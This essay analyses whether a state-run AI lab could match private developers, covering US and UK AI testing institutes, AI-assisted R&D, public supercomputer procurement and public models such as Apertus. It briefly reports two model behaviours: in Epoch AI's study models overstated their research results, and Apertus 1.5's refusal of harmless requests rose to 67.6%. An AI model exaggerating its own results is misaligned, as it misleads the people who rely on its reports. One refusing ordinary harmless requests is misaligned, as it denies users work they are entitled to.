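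That June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Under both names it has tested models before release through voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing these agreements. The government can evidently get access to private models, but it has struggled to keep a leader for the team that tests them.

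In April 2026 the administration planned to make a former Anthropic researcher the centre's director and then changed its mind. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes officials hiring and firing a director within days that month, presumably the same person. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the head of the parent institute was still the centre's acting director.

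In October the White House was planning to take three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence, while critics feared that its findings would become political.

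Money is part of the difference between the two countries. The American centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The $10 million would pay 34 people at the federal limit on total pay and leave nothing for compute. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* warns that even a budget as large as Britain's might not give the centre enough authority, because no law sets out its responsibilities.

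Pay limits explain much less. At $1.30 to the pound, Britain's top package of £145,000 is about $189,000, below the $228,000 that some US agencies can pay a senior scientist. Private-sector researchers earn more in San Francisco than in London, so a federal salary is harder to accept there. Still, a former Anthropic researcher was apparently willing to run the centre under federal rules, and the administration, not the researcher, ended the arrangement.

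Both governments have long histories of failed IT projects and outdated systems, yet one built a research team of more than 100 people while the other could not keep a director for half a year. Their IT records would not have predicted this difference. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit the evidence that agencies within the same state differ widely.

The American case also involved unclear leadership and changing instructions, which did much of the damage at HealthCare.gov. These problems can ruin a research group as easily as a website, and they may harm research even more because skilled researchers are scarce and can find another job in a week.

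### Whether AI makes scarce researchers less necessary

A government that can't hire enough researchers might hope to use AI instead. AI systems already do a large share of the engineering at private labs. On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". Burnham read this out to members of Parliament in an exchange published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute also wrote that it is highly uncertain how far the process will go.

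The evaluator METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

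AI has been less successful at inventing new methods. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results. A lab that used AI to make up for a lack of experienced researchers might not catch such exaggerations.

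By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company had found no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect became noticeable only that autumn.

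METR's and Epoch AI's results are compatible because the tasks differ. Models are now excellent at work whose results a computer can check, but much less reliable at finding a new idea and judging whether it worked. Epoch AI's finding could soon be out of date, because two newer models did better on its task. But those models had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

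If this pattern holds, AI helps first with the part of the staffing problem that governments already find easier. As an invented example, suppose engineering takes up 70% of a research team's time and judgement takes up 30%. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast, the team finishes in 37% of the original time and spends about 81% of that on judgement. A state-run AI lab would need fewer engineers, and its few experienced researchers would matter even more.

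The benefit also depends on which models the lab can use. Researchers at leading companies can use stronger models than the ones their companies have released. A government limited to open-weight models would be further behind. If the four-to-seven-month gap that the AI Security Institute found in hacking also applied to research tasks, and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the government's models would have a quarter to a half of the time horizon of the best private ones. That might be enough to build a decent public model, but overtaking the leaders would be harder because their researchers would get more help from AI.

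A government could pay for access to the best released models, but the companies decide what to release and to whom. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The agreements that give the British and American institutes early access are for testing, and the companies would be unlikely to let a government use that access to build a rival. So unless the state already owned a leading lab, it would probably get the least help from AI when it most needed to replace the researchers it could not hire.

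## Are governments better at buying computing power than at building software?

A state-run AI lab needs chips as well as good researchers. Buying chips is a different job from building a benefits website, and governments have decades of practice at it from buying supercomputers for science and weapons research.

### Why buying compute is a different job

An agency that orders software pays for programmers' labour and often can't judge the result until late in the project. An agency that orders a cluster, a large set of chips wired together to work as one computer, pays mostly for equipment. It can specify the number of chips, the memory and the speed it wants, and refuse to pay until the machine passes a test. This removes much of the trouble that GAO found in federal IT, where agencies often failed to define what they wanted. Only a few companies can supply a cluster. Nvidia and AMD design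 most of the AI chips on the open market, and HPE assembles many of the largest public machines.

A government can still specify the wrong machine. If it bought supercomputers for their place in the Top500, the best-known ranking, it could end up with a poor AI cluster. The Top500 measures speed at the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need, while AI training mostly uses low precision. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, entered the ranking in November 2026 in 14th place with 221 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second). The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates Lux, rates it at 20,000 petaflops for AI training.

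A cluster also needs electricity, a building with cooling, a fast network between the chips and people who can keep it all running. A state can speed up some of these much more than others:

- **Chips.** Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require a company to fill its order before those of commercial customers. This moves the government up the queue but doesn't create more chips, and factories in Taiwan, which American law doesn't reach, make most of the best ones.
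- **Power and land.** Large data centres can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in some places, according to the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. Governments can shorten the permit process and offer their own land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy picked four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for AI data centres that private companies would build.
- **Finance.** A state can borrow more cheaply than any AI company, or promise to buy computing time so that a builder can borrow.
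- **Operators.** Permits and priority orders are no help here. A new public lab would have to compete for the same engineers as everyone else, or use the ones who already run public supercomputers.

### How late, and at what cost?

The costs in this table are the announced contract or project prices. The prices for the American machines leave out most of the cost of electricity and staff.

| Machine | Promised | Delivered | Announced cost |
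|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (Oak Ridge) | Delivery in 2021, acceptance in 2022 | Record speed in May 2022, full access for scientists in April 2023 | $600 million |
| Aurora (Argonne, near Chicago) | 2018, later changed to 2021 | Fully installed in June 2023, open to scientists in January 2025 | $200 million, later $500 million |
| El Capitan (Livermore, California) | Delivery in late 2022, in use by late 2023 | Record speed in November 2024, inaugurated in January 2025 | $600 million |
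| Isambard-AI (Bristol, UK) | Summer 2024 | July 2025 | £225 million |

Only Frontier came close to its dates, and Aurora missed its dates by the most. Intel dropped the chip that Aurora's original design relied on, so in 2017 the Department of Energy and Intel replaced the plan with one for a machine more than five times as fast. Intel then struggled to make the new chips too. Scientists got access about seven years after the original date, although to a much better computer. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne and partners celebrate Aurora supercomputer’s impact on science*, published for the ribbon-cutting in July 2025, describes Aurora as already in use for brain mapping and aircraft design.

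These machines therefore kept to schedule no better than ordinary public IT projects, most of which also finish late. They did better on cost and function. None of the four is known to have gone far over its final contract price, and all of them run. Intel also bore part of the loss on Aurora, taking a charge of about $300 million in 2021, whereas CMS bore the risk of higher costs on HealthCare.gov. But four famous machines are not a random sample, and a laboratory has an incentive to publicise the ones that worked.

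Lockwood argues that leading supercomputers arrive late because they depend on technology nobody has built before. This explanation fits Aurora well. The American laboratories often sign a contract years before the chips exist and pay the supplier to help develop them. A lab that only wanted to train models could avoid most of this risk by buying chips already on sale.

The Department of Energy has tried something like that with Lux. In October 2025, its *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) promised Lux for early 2026 and said that sharing the investment with companies would cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer "from years to months". *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the machine was live. It's unclear when the first users got access. If it was that month, Lux took just over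 a year from the announcement, which is fast for a public machine, but it arrived more than six months later than promised.

### Who does the buying

The American record owes a lot to the contractor-operated national laboratories. The Department of Energy pays for the machines, but the contractors' staff specify them, negotiate with the suppliers, test them and run them for years. Staff often stay long enough to buy several machines. Oak Ridge has installed seven flagship supercomputers since 2004, and each of the last four before Lux was the fastest in the world in its time, according to OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* (2025). CMS had no comparable experience when it bought HealthCare.gov.

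Laboratory staff also help design the computers. In July 2026, NNSA, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, announced that Los Alamos National Laboratory was designing two new ones with HPE and Nvidia (NNSA 2026). A state-run AI lab could use these teams from its first day, a much better start than most agencies have with software. However, the teams have learned to serve scientists, and a frontier lab would need different things from them.

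The French government renationalised the supercomputer maker Bull, which then won the €387 million contract for Lumi-AI, a European public machine in Finland (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). Bull still has to buy its AI chips from other companies, so state ownership doesn't secure the supply of the scarcest component.

### How fast private companies build

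The usual private-sector comparison is Colossus, a cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in a disused appliance factory in Memphis. Nvidia announced in October 2024 that xAI had built the site and its 100,000-chip cluster in 122 days, and had begun training 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived.

Musk announced the start of training on Colossus on July 22, 2024, when the local grid could supply only a small fraction of the power that 100,000 chips need, so most of the chips can't have been running. He called the cluster complete in early September, but the regional power authority did not approve the 150 megawatts xAI had asked for until November. xAI filled the gap with portable gas turbines, which it ran for about a year without air permits, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need them. A public agency would find that hard to do. Still, Epoch AI put Colossus at about 200,000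 chips by March 2025, with hardware worth about $7 billion. Even on the most sceptical reading of the dates, xAI installed roughly 50 times as many chips as Lux has, in less time.

Colossus is also unusually fast for a private project. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took about 15 months from the start of construction in June 2024 to having its first two buildings running by September 2025. Isambard-AI took 22 months from the announcement of its site to full service. So the typical private project is much larger than a good public one, but it isn't built several times faster.

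### The shrinking public share

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' share of the total performance of AI supercomputers in Epoch AI's dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest had mixed ownership. Pilz and colleagues note that the real shift may be larger, because companies are less likely to publish details of their machines. But public bodies can use more computing power than they own, because they can rent private computers through cloud services.

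Governments kept buying, but companies started to spend far more, and the gap suggests that the public share has kept falling since. The company figures below are from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The largest government figure is the US government's commitment to the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science, which Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*.

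| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amazon, capital plan for 2026 | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet, capital plan for 2026 | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft, capital plan for 2026 | about $170 billion |
| Meta, capital plan for 2026 | up to $145 billion |
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments by July 2026 | more than $5 billion |
| Lux and its successor Discovery, public and private money | more than $1 billion |
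| Lumi-AI contract | €387 million |

The four companies together plan to spend up to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend as much as the federal government has committed to Genesis in less than three days. A state-run AI lab would not need to match them, because their plans include warehouses and offices as well as data centres, and most of the computers will serve customers. A fairer comparison is the roughly $9 billion that OpenAI was on course to spend on R&D compute in 2025. That is still more than the entire annual budget of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which pays for most of the laboratories' open research.

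### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directed the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, cloud services and federal scientific data in one platform. Scientists would use the platform to train AI models for particular fields and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The order does not call for training a general-purpose model that could compete with Claude or GPT.

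The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the computers available, and 270 days, or until late August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on one challenge. The order provided no money and made the demonstration, the fellowships and the joint funding programmes subject to what Congress had already appropriated.

In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced its first 278 projects, and a White House official put federal commitments at more than $5 billion, as Burt reported. In October the department awarded another $159 million for larger projects, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. The department's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. An equal split of $5 billion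 would have given each project about $17 million, too little for a serious attempt at a frontier model, and many actually received far less.

Lux is the first new supercomputer for the Genesis Mission, and Discovery should follow in 2028. Some of the money may have come at the expense of other science. But in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, the official in charge, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

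Private companies are involved at almost every level. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 of them promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. That is nearly half the federal commitment, but credits are worth less than cash. They cost the company less than their face value, and researchers can spend them only on that company's products. Large teams also needed a private partner to apply for one $293 million round of funding, and more companies than universities or laboratories took part in the first 278 awards.

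The arrangement for Lux goes further, with Oak Ridge hosting the machine and AMD sharing the cost. Half of the machine's time goes to Genesis, and the other half is for paying users, including AMD, which will use it for development and testing. The original announcement said that Lux would use Oracle's cloud, but Lockwood noticed that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026.

Many companies are involved in Genesis, so the Hamiltonian Journal, published by a student foreign-policy society, goes too far when it complains that Genesis has no way to draw on the private sector's ability to build at scale. But the partners have lent Genesis a small part of their capacity and kept control of the rest. Genesis is therefore good evidence that the US government can quickly organise companies and laboratories around AI, but much weaker evidence about whether it could give a single team a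 frontier-sized cluster.

### Queues and dedicated clusters

A public supercomputer may have much the same chips as a private cluster, but the rules for using them are very different. A scientific machine serves hundreds of projects. An annual competition called INCITE allocates most of the computing time on the Department of Energy's largest open computers. Researchers typically apply by June for time that starts in January. Winners receive a fixed number of node-hours (a node is a group of chips, eight of them on Lux). They then submit each job to a queue, where software decides when it runs. Most centres also limit how long a job may run, so a training run of several months has to stop and restart many times, saving its progress each time.

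This is a fair way to divide an expensive public machine, and it keeps the machine busy, but it also makes waits long. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, jobs arrive at random, vary randomly in length and run one at a time. The average wait is then u/(1 − u) times the average job length, where u is the share of time the machine is in use.

| Share of time in use | Average wait, in job lengths | Time for a one-day experiment, including the wait |
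|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 days |
| 80% | 4 | 5 days |
| 90% | 9 | 10 days |

Real supercomputers run many jobs at once, so their waits are shorter, but waits still rise steeply as a machine fills up. A lab whose next experiment depends on the last one would complete five times as many rounds on the half-empty machine as on the 90% full one, though an auditor would probably see the unused capacity as waste.

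The leaders of a private lab don't have to wait in a queue for computing power. If a small experiment looks promising, they can take chips from other teams the next day and reserve most of a cluster for one run. Rules that limit this power slow a lab down, but they can also protect work that its leaders find less urgent. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team working on the safety of future AI, and Fortune reported the next year that the team never got it.

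Public centres can change their rules for a particular project, as the Swiss did when they adapted their Alps supercomputer to train the language model Apertus. Lux is also more flexible than its predecessors. Paying projects can start in any month, and partners can run jobs on nearly the whole machine at once. But the smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, about 5% of what Lux provides in a year, and AMD helps decide who gets much of the paid time.

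### Money, speed or control?

The US government already owns at least one machine that might be large enough to train a strong public model. El Capitan has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast on paper as an Nvidia H100. OpenAI used H100s to train GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number is 40,000. Training would probably take longer on El Capitan because its network and software are better suited to simulations. But the main obstacle is that the government uses the machine for nuclear weapons research. For a lab with modest aims, the first limit would therefore be control over who uses the machine. Changing that would cost little, but a president or minister would have to take the machine away from users who have a strong claim to it.

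No such decision has been made for Genesis, whose 297 projects share half of Lux. That half comes to 1.75 million node-hours a year, or 14 million chip-hours. Each Lux chip is nominally about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at the same precision, so this equals about 35 million H100-hours. By Epoch AI's estimates, the GPT-4.5 run took at least 86 million. If all the projects gave up their time on Lux for a single run of that size, the run would take about two and a half years.

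Money would be the first constraint on a state lab that wanted to lead the field. Existing public machines are too small and too few for the thousands of experiments behind a frontier model, and matching OpenAI's R&D compute for 2025 would cost more each year than the Office of Science receives. The United States can afford this amount, which is little more than a thousandth of federal spending, but legislators would have to agree to give it to a single lab.

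Speed also matters more to this kind of lab. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months between 2019 and 2025. If that pace continues, opening a year late would cut a cluster's performance relative to the leading machines by about 60%. A government with enough money could avoid some of the delay by renting a finished cluster from a cloud company, if one had capacity to spare. But it couldn't buy control over who uses a public cluster in the same way, because the more the cluster costs, the more agencies, universities and legislators will want a share of its time.

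## How good are the AI models that public bodies have trained?

A few public bodies have given one team control of thousands of chips for months, and the language models they trained are the most direct evidence of how well a state-run AI lab might do. Apertus is the best documented of these models. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

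### How the Swiss trained Apertus

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues trained both models on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) in 1,811 languages (*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, 2025). They also published their code and the means to rebuild the training data, which few developers do.

Training ran on Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. The 70B model used between 2,048 and 4,096 of them at a time. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS devoted more than 10 million chip-hours to this model and other, more specialised ones.

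Alps normally serves many kinds of science, so CSCS had to change how it shared the machine. Its software divides Alps into separate virtual clusters, each with its own settings. This let engineers change the system used to train Apertus without disturbing the climate scientists, and lend the project more chips near a deadline. CSCS also let jobs run for 48 hours, kept spare chips ready in case some failed, and had each job queue the next one.

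The training campaign still went badly at first. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe the faults in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*:

- **Storage.** The training data sat on a file system that other scientists were using, so their jobs slowed Apertus down unpredictably. Engineers moved the data to faster flash storage and kept the model's saved progress on hard disks, which handle long writes well. The problem came back with the 8B model, which trained faster and so read data faster.
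- **Network.** Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Some small control messages were waiting behind ordinary data whenever the network was busy. CSCS worked with its suppliers to trace the delay to a software library and give those messages the right priority.
- **Operating system.** A bug in Linux kept crashing machines. Programmers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest version that CSCS had approved for Alps did not include it. Engineers got around the bug by modifying Nvidia's driver.
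- **Memory.** Linux sometimes filled the chips' memory with copies of files, which left too little for training. CSCS began to clear these copies before each job and to reject any machine with less than 90% of its chip memory free.

A storm also interrupted the cooling system, which uses lake water. Internet providers raised an alarm when the team checked websites' permissions so quickly that the checks looked like an attack.

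Faults that hardly matter on a few machines can stop a job that needs hundreds. In later work on Alps, a program sometimes assigned the same network port twice. Coles and colleagues report that the risk of this was about 0.6% on a small scale and 78% on 256 machines. If 0.6% is the risk for each machine, the chance of at least one clash among 256 is 1 − 0.994^256, or about 79%, which is close to the reported figure.

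After the repairs, the 70B run was stable for weeks at a time. On 4,096 chips it processed 723 tokens per second per chip, roughly 30% of the chips' nominal speed. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so the Swiss run was less efficient, but the gap is acceptable for a first attempt.

Coles and colleagues were writing about their own work, but they are frank about what went wrong. The project they describe was very different from HealthCare.gov. The engineers could measure the problem, had the authority to change almost any layer of the system, and worked directly with the researchers and suppliers. CSCS put screens around its offices to show how training was going, whereas the HealthCare.gov team for a while relied on CNN to find out how its site was doing.

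### A private model with the same compute

Training a model of this type takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. For the 70B model, that gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Hernández-Cano and colleagues' more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10^24. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in July 2024, has the same number of parameters as Apertus and trained on slightly more than 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives almost the same answer. Training took about 6 million chip-hours for Apertus and, by Meta's count, 7 million for Llama, on chips of the same generation.

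The final runs therefore used nearly equal resources, and most of the difference in quality should come from data, methods and organisation. These are the scores that Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured before either developer trained its model to follow instructions:

| Test (% correct) | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language, average of six tests | 65.8 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
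| Factual knowledge, average of seven tests | 56.9 | 53.2 | 58.9 | 66.7 |
| MMLU, academic subjects (one of the seven) | 61.6 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 75.9 |
| SwitzerlandQA, facts about Switzerland (one of the seven) | 62.1 | 58.5 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

The tie between the large models on general language slightly overstates how well Apertus did. On one of the six tests, HellaSwag, Llama 70B scored lower than the much smaller Llama 8B, which suggests a measurement error. Without that test, Llama 70B leads Apertus by 1.2 points.

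On the factual tests, Switzerland's small Apertus model beat Meta's by 3.7 points, but the large one lost by 7.8. Meta's score rose 13.5 points from its 8 billion parameter model to its 70 billion one, while Apertus's rose only 2.0 with nearly nine times the compute. The large Apertus even scored lower than the small one on questions about Switzerland.

### Why the large model fell short

The Swiss followed stricter rules on data, which is the obvious excuse for their model's performance. They left out any website that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies made before it opted out. They also removed personal information and toxic text, and used only code with a permissive licence. To stop the model from memorising documents, they ignored 2% of tokens when calculating its errors.

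The team also drew about 40% of its data from languages other than English, compared with about 8% for Llama 3.1. Meta's model was therefore trained on much more English, the language of many of the tests.

These choices probably made Apertus somewhat worse, but they applied to both sizes, and the 8B model did well. Fan and colleagues, who worked on the project, found in 2025 that respecting opt-outs caused almost no loss of general knowledge in models with 1.5 billion parameters, though it hurt performance in some specialised fields such as biomedicine. The rules could matter more for a large model, which can store more of the rare facts in the excluded text.

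Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect instead that they set the 70B model's peak learning rate too low. The learning rate controls how much the model changes at each training step. Lowering it near the end of training usually improves a model noticeably, but it hardly improved the 70B model. They write that, because of the tight schedule, they "were unable to establish proper scaling rules for learning rate".

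The figures support this explanation. The team tested its design mostly on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Its largest trial against another developer's recipe used a 7-billion-parameter model and 80 billion tokens, or about 3.4 × 10^21 operations. The final run used nearly 1,900 times as many operations. A design choice that helps in small trials can lose its advantage at that scale, as in the earlier example of two loss curves.

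The final 70B run also used perhaps 60% of the project's chip-hours (about 6 million of roughly 10 million), whereas final runs accounted for less than 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The Swiss had enough compute to train a 70B model, but they lacked the time and compute to learn how to train it well. A fixed date left too little time for tests, as in the government IT projects, and this is the closest Apertus comes to their problems.

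Meta had advantages unrelated to private ownership. It had already trained two generations of Llama, while the Swiss model came from the first full training campaign on Alps. But the Swiss started later and could use methods and datasets published in the meantime. Comparing one pair of models isn't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from being public.

The finished chatbots were further apart. Apertus 70B scored 69.6% on MMLU and 30.8% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Llama 3.3, a later Meta model of the same size, scored 87.5% and 60.3%. One reason is that the Swiss had not yet used reinforcement learning. Heise's *Apertus tested*, an outside review, also concluded that Apertus could not compete with the state of the art.

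### What Apertus 1.5 added

The Swiss released a second version on July 29, 2026 (Swiss IT Magazine, *Apertus 1.5*). Their technical report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), followed in October and describes how they continued training the old models instead of starting again. They trained the 70B model on 2 trillion more tokens, which took about 13% as much compute as the original run.

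Apertus 1.5 accepts images and audio and can process texts of up to 262,144 tokens, four times the previous limit. It has an optional mode for working through a problem before answering. This time the team also used reinforcement learning.

Xu and colleagues compared the 70B model with its predecessor and several rivals, with the reasoning mode off in all of them:

| Test (%) | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
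|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 59.9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| SwitzerlandQA | 67.3 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

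Apertus improved a lot in ten months, especially in mathematics and following instructions. But Apertus 1.5 is still behind Llama 3.3, an older model that Meta released in December 2024, on all six tests. Gemma 4, from Google, and Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are further ahead with less than half as many parameters. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so 32.1% is not much better than guessing.

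The 8B version is more competitive. It scored 87.1% on following instructions, the highest of any model of its class in the comparison, including Alibaba's.

Some things got worse. Asked short factual questions, the 70B model gave a false answer 59.6% of the time, up from 54.0%. It also became very cautious. On a test of harmless requests that look harmful, its refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6% in the later stages of training. (Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the trend means more than the level.)

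People do use the models. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads of Apertus and some real applications, but finds that weak results on important tasks still limit the model's appeal. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one developer can download a model many times.

The project now plans two releases a year, according to an interview published by the IT firm ti8m. Whether it can keep that up depends partly on staff. The first technical report lists a core team of 17, of whom only six are in the core team for version 1.5, though two more are listed as contributors. The three leaders stayed. Such turnover is to be expected in a university team, where many members are students who will leave, but it means the project has to keep rebuilding its tacit knowledge.

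### Public models elsewhere

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre that belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, briefly led Hugging Face's ranking of open models with Falcon 180B (September 2023), slightly ahead of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, some four and a half times as many as Llama 2 70B. Falcon therefore shows that a state with enough money can train a model that ranks near the top, but it used a lot of extra compute for a small lead. The institute's next models were much smaller, and no Falcon model is among the rivals in Xu and colleagues' main tables.

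Abu Dhabi's state-founded AI university has done better recently. Its K2-V2, which also has 70 billion parameters, scored 88.1% on MMLU and 72.4% on MATH in the Swiss tests. Those scores are well above those of Apertus 1.5 and about level with or above those of Llama 3.3. K2-V2 scored only 31.1% on following instructions, possibly because its developers designed it to reason before answering. A reasoning version, K2 Think V2, solved 84.6% of the problems from a hard 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 27.9% for Apertus 1.5 70B in reasoning mode. K2 is the strongest evidence in these comparisons that a public institution can train a good large model.

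BLOOM was trained in 2022 on France's public Jean Zay supercomputer. Hugging Face coordinated the more than 1,000 volunteers who took part, so the project's management was largely not public. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and used slightly more compute. Although it came two years later, it ranked below the original GPT-3 in a Stanford comparison of mostly English tasks. Its training was divided among 46 human languages, which helps explain the result. By 2026 BLOOM was mainly of historical interest.

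Several European countries and Saudi Arabia have paid for smaller models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the chatbot versions in 2025 alongside two private ones:

| Model | Main public backer | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Switzerland | 60.9 | 62.9 | 71.7 |
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi Arabia | 62.9 | 58.2 | 65.4 |
| EuroLLM 9B | European Union | 58.4 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
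| Salamandra 7B | Spain | 52.4 | 22.7 | 33.6 |
| Teuken 7B | Germany | 49.0 | 38.1 | 31.6 |
| Minerva 7B | Italy | 30.7 | 13.6 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (Meta) | 72.4 | 84.5 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | None (Alibaba) | 79.1 | 89.5 | 86.5 |

Both private models beat every public one on all three tests. The public models also differ widely, and compute does not explain all of the difference. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Salamandra on nearly 13 trillion tokens, so Salamandra used almost as much compute as Apertus 8B. But its chatbot was much worse at mathematics and following instructions, probably because the later stages of training differed. Spain has since released a larger model, ALIA-40b.

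The three tests may be slightly unfair to the other public models, because the Swiss team ran them and could check its progress against most of them during development. Several of the models also prioritize a national language, and skill in that language counts for little on these tests.

AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained its first small SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023. It then switched to adapting open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba to Southeast Asian languages such as Filipino, Burmese and Tamil. The adapted models usually beat the originals in AI Singapore's own tests of those languages. Adapting models is a useful public service, but it provides little evidence about whether Singapore could train a leading model itself.

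### State and private laboratories in China

China's well-funded state laboratories and private developers face the same chip shortages and recruit from many of the same universities. Comparing them avoids some of the differences that would affect a comparison between, say, Switzerland and California.

Beijing's city government and China's science ministry backed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence from 2018. In 2021 the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Only a fraction of these were active for any one token, and the model was never widely used. The model's technical leader, Tang Jie, also helped found the company now called Z.ai. The academy has since had more success with research tools and with models that combine text and images. Xu and colleagues followed the approach of one of these models, Emu3, when they added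 images to Apertus.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020 with the city's support, can build competitive small models. In its own tests from January 2025, its InternLM3 8B scored 76.6% on MMLU, while Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 76.8%. InternLM3 was trained on 4 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. But at the largest sizes, the laboratory depended on Alibaba, a private company. When it built Intern-S1, a large model for science, later that year, it started from Alibaba's Qwen3 and trained it further.

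The Chinese models best known abroad, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, came from private firms. So even a government that strongly supports AI has not produced its country's leading general models in its own laboratories. This is stronger evidence against a state-run AI lab than the record of any American government website, because it concerns building AI models, the work such a lab would do.

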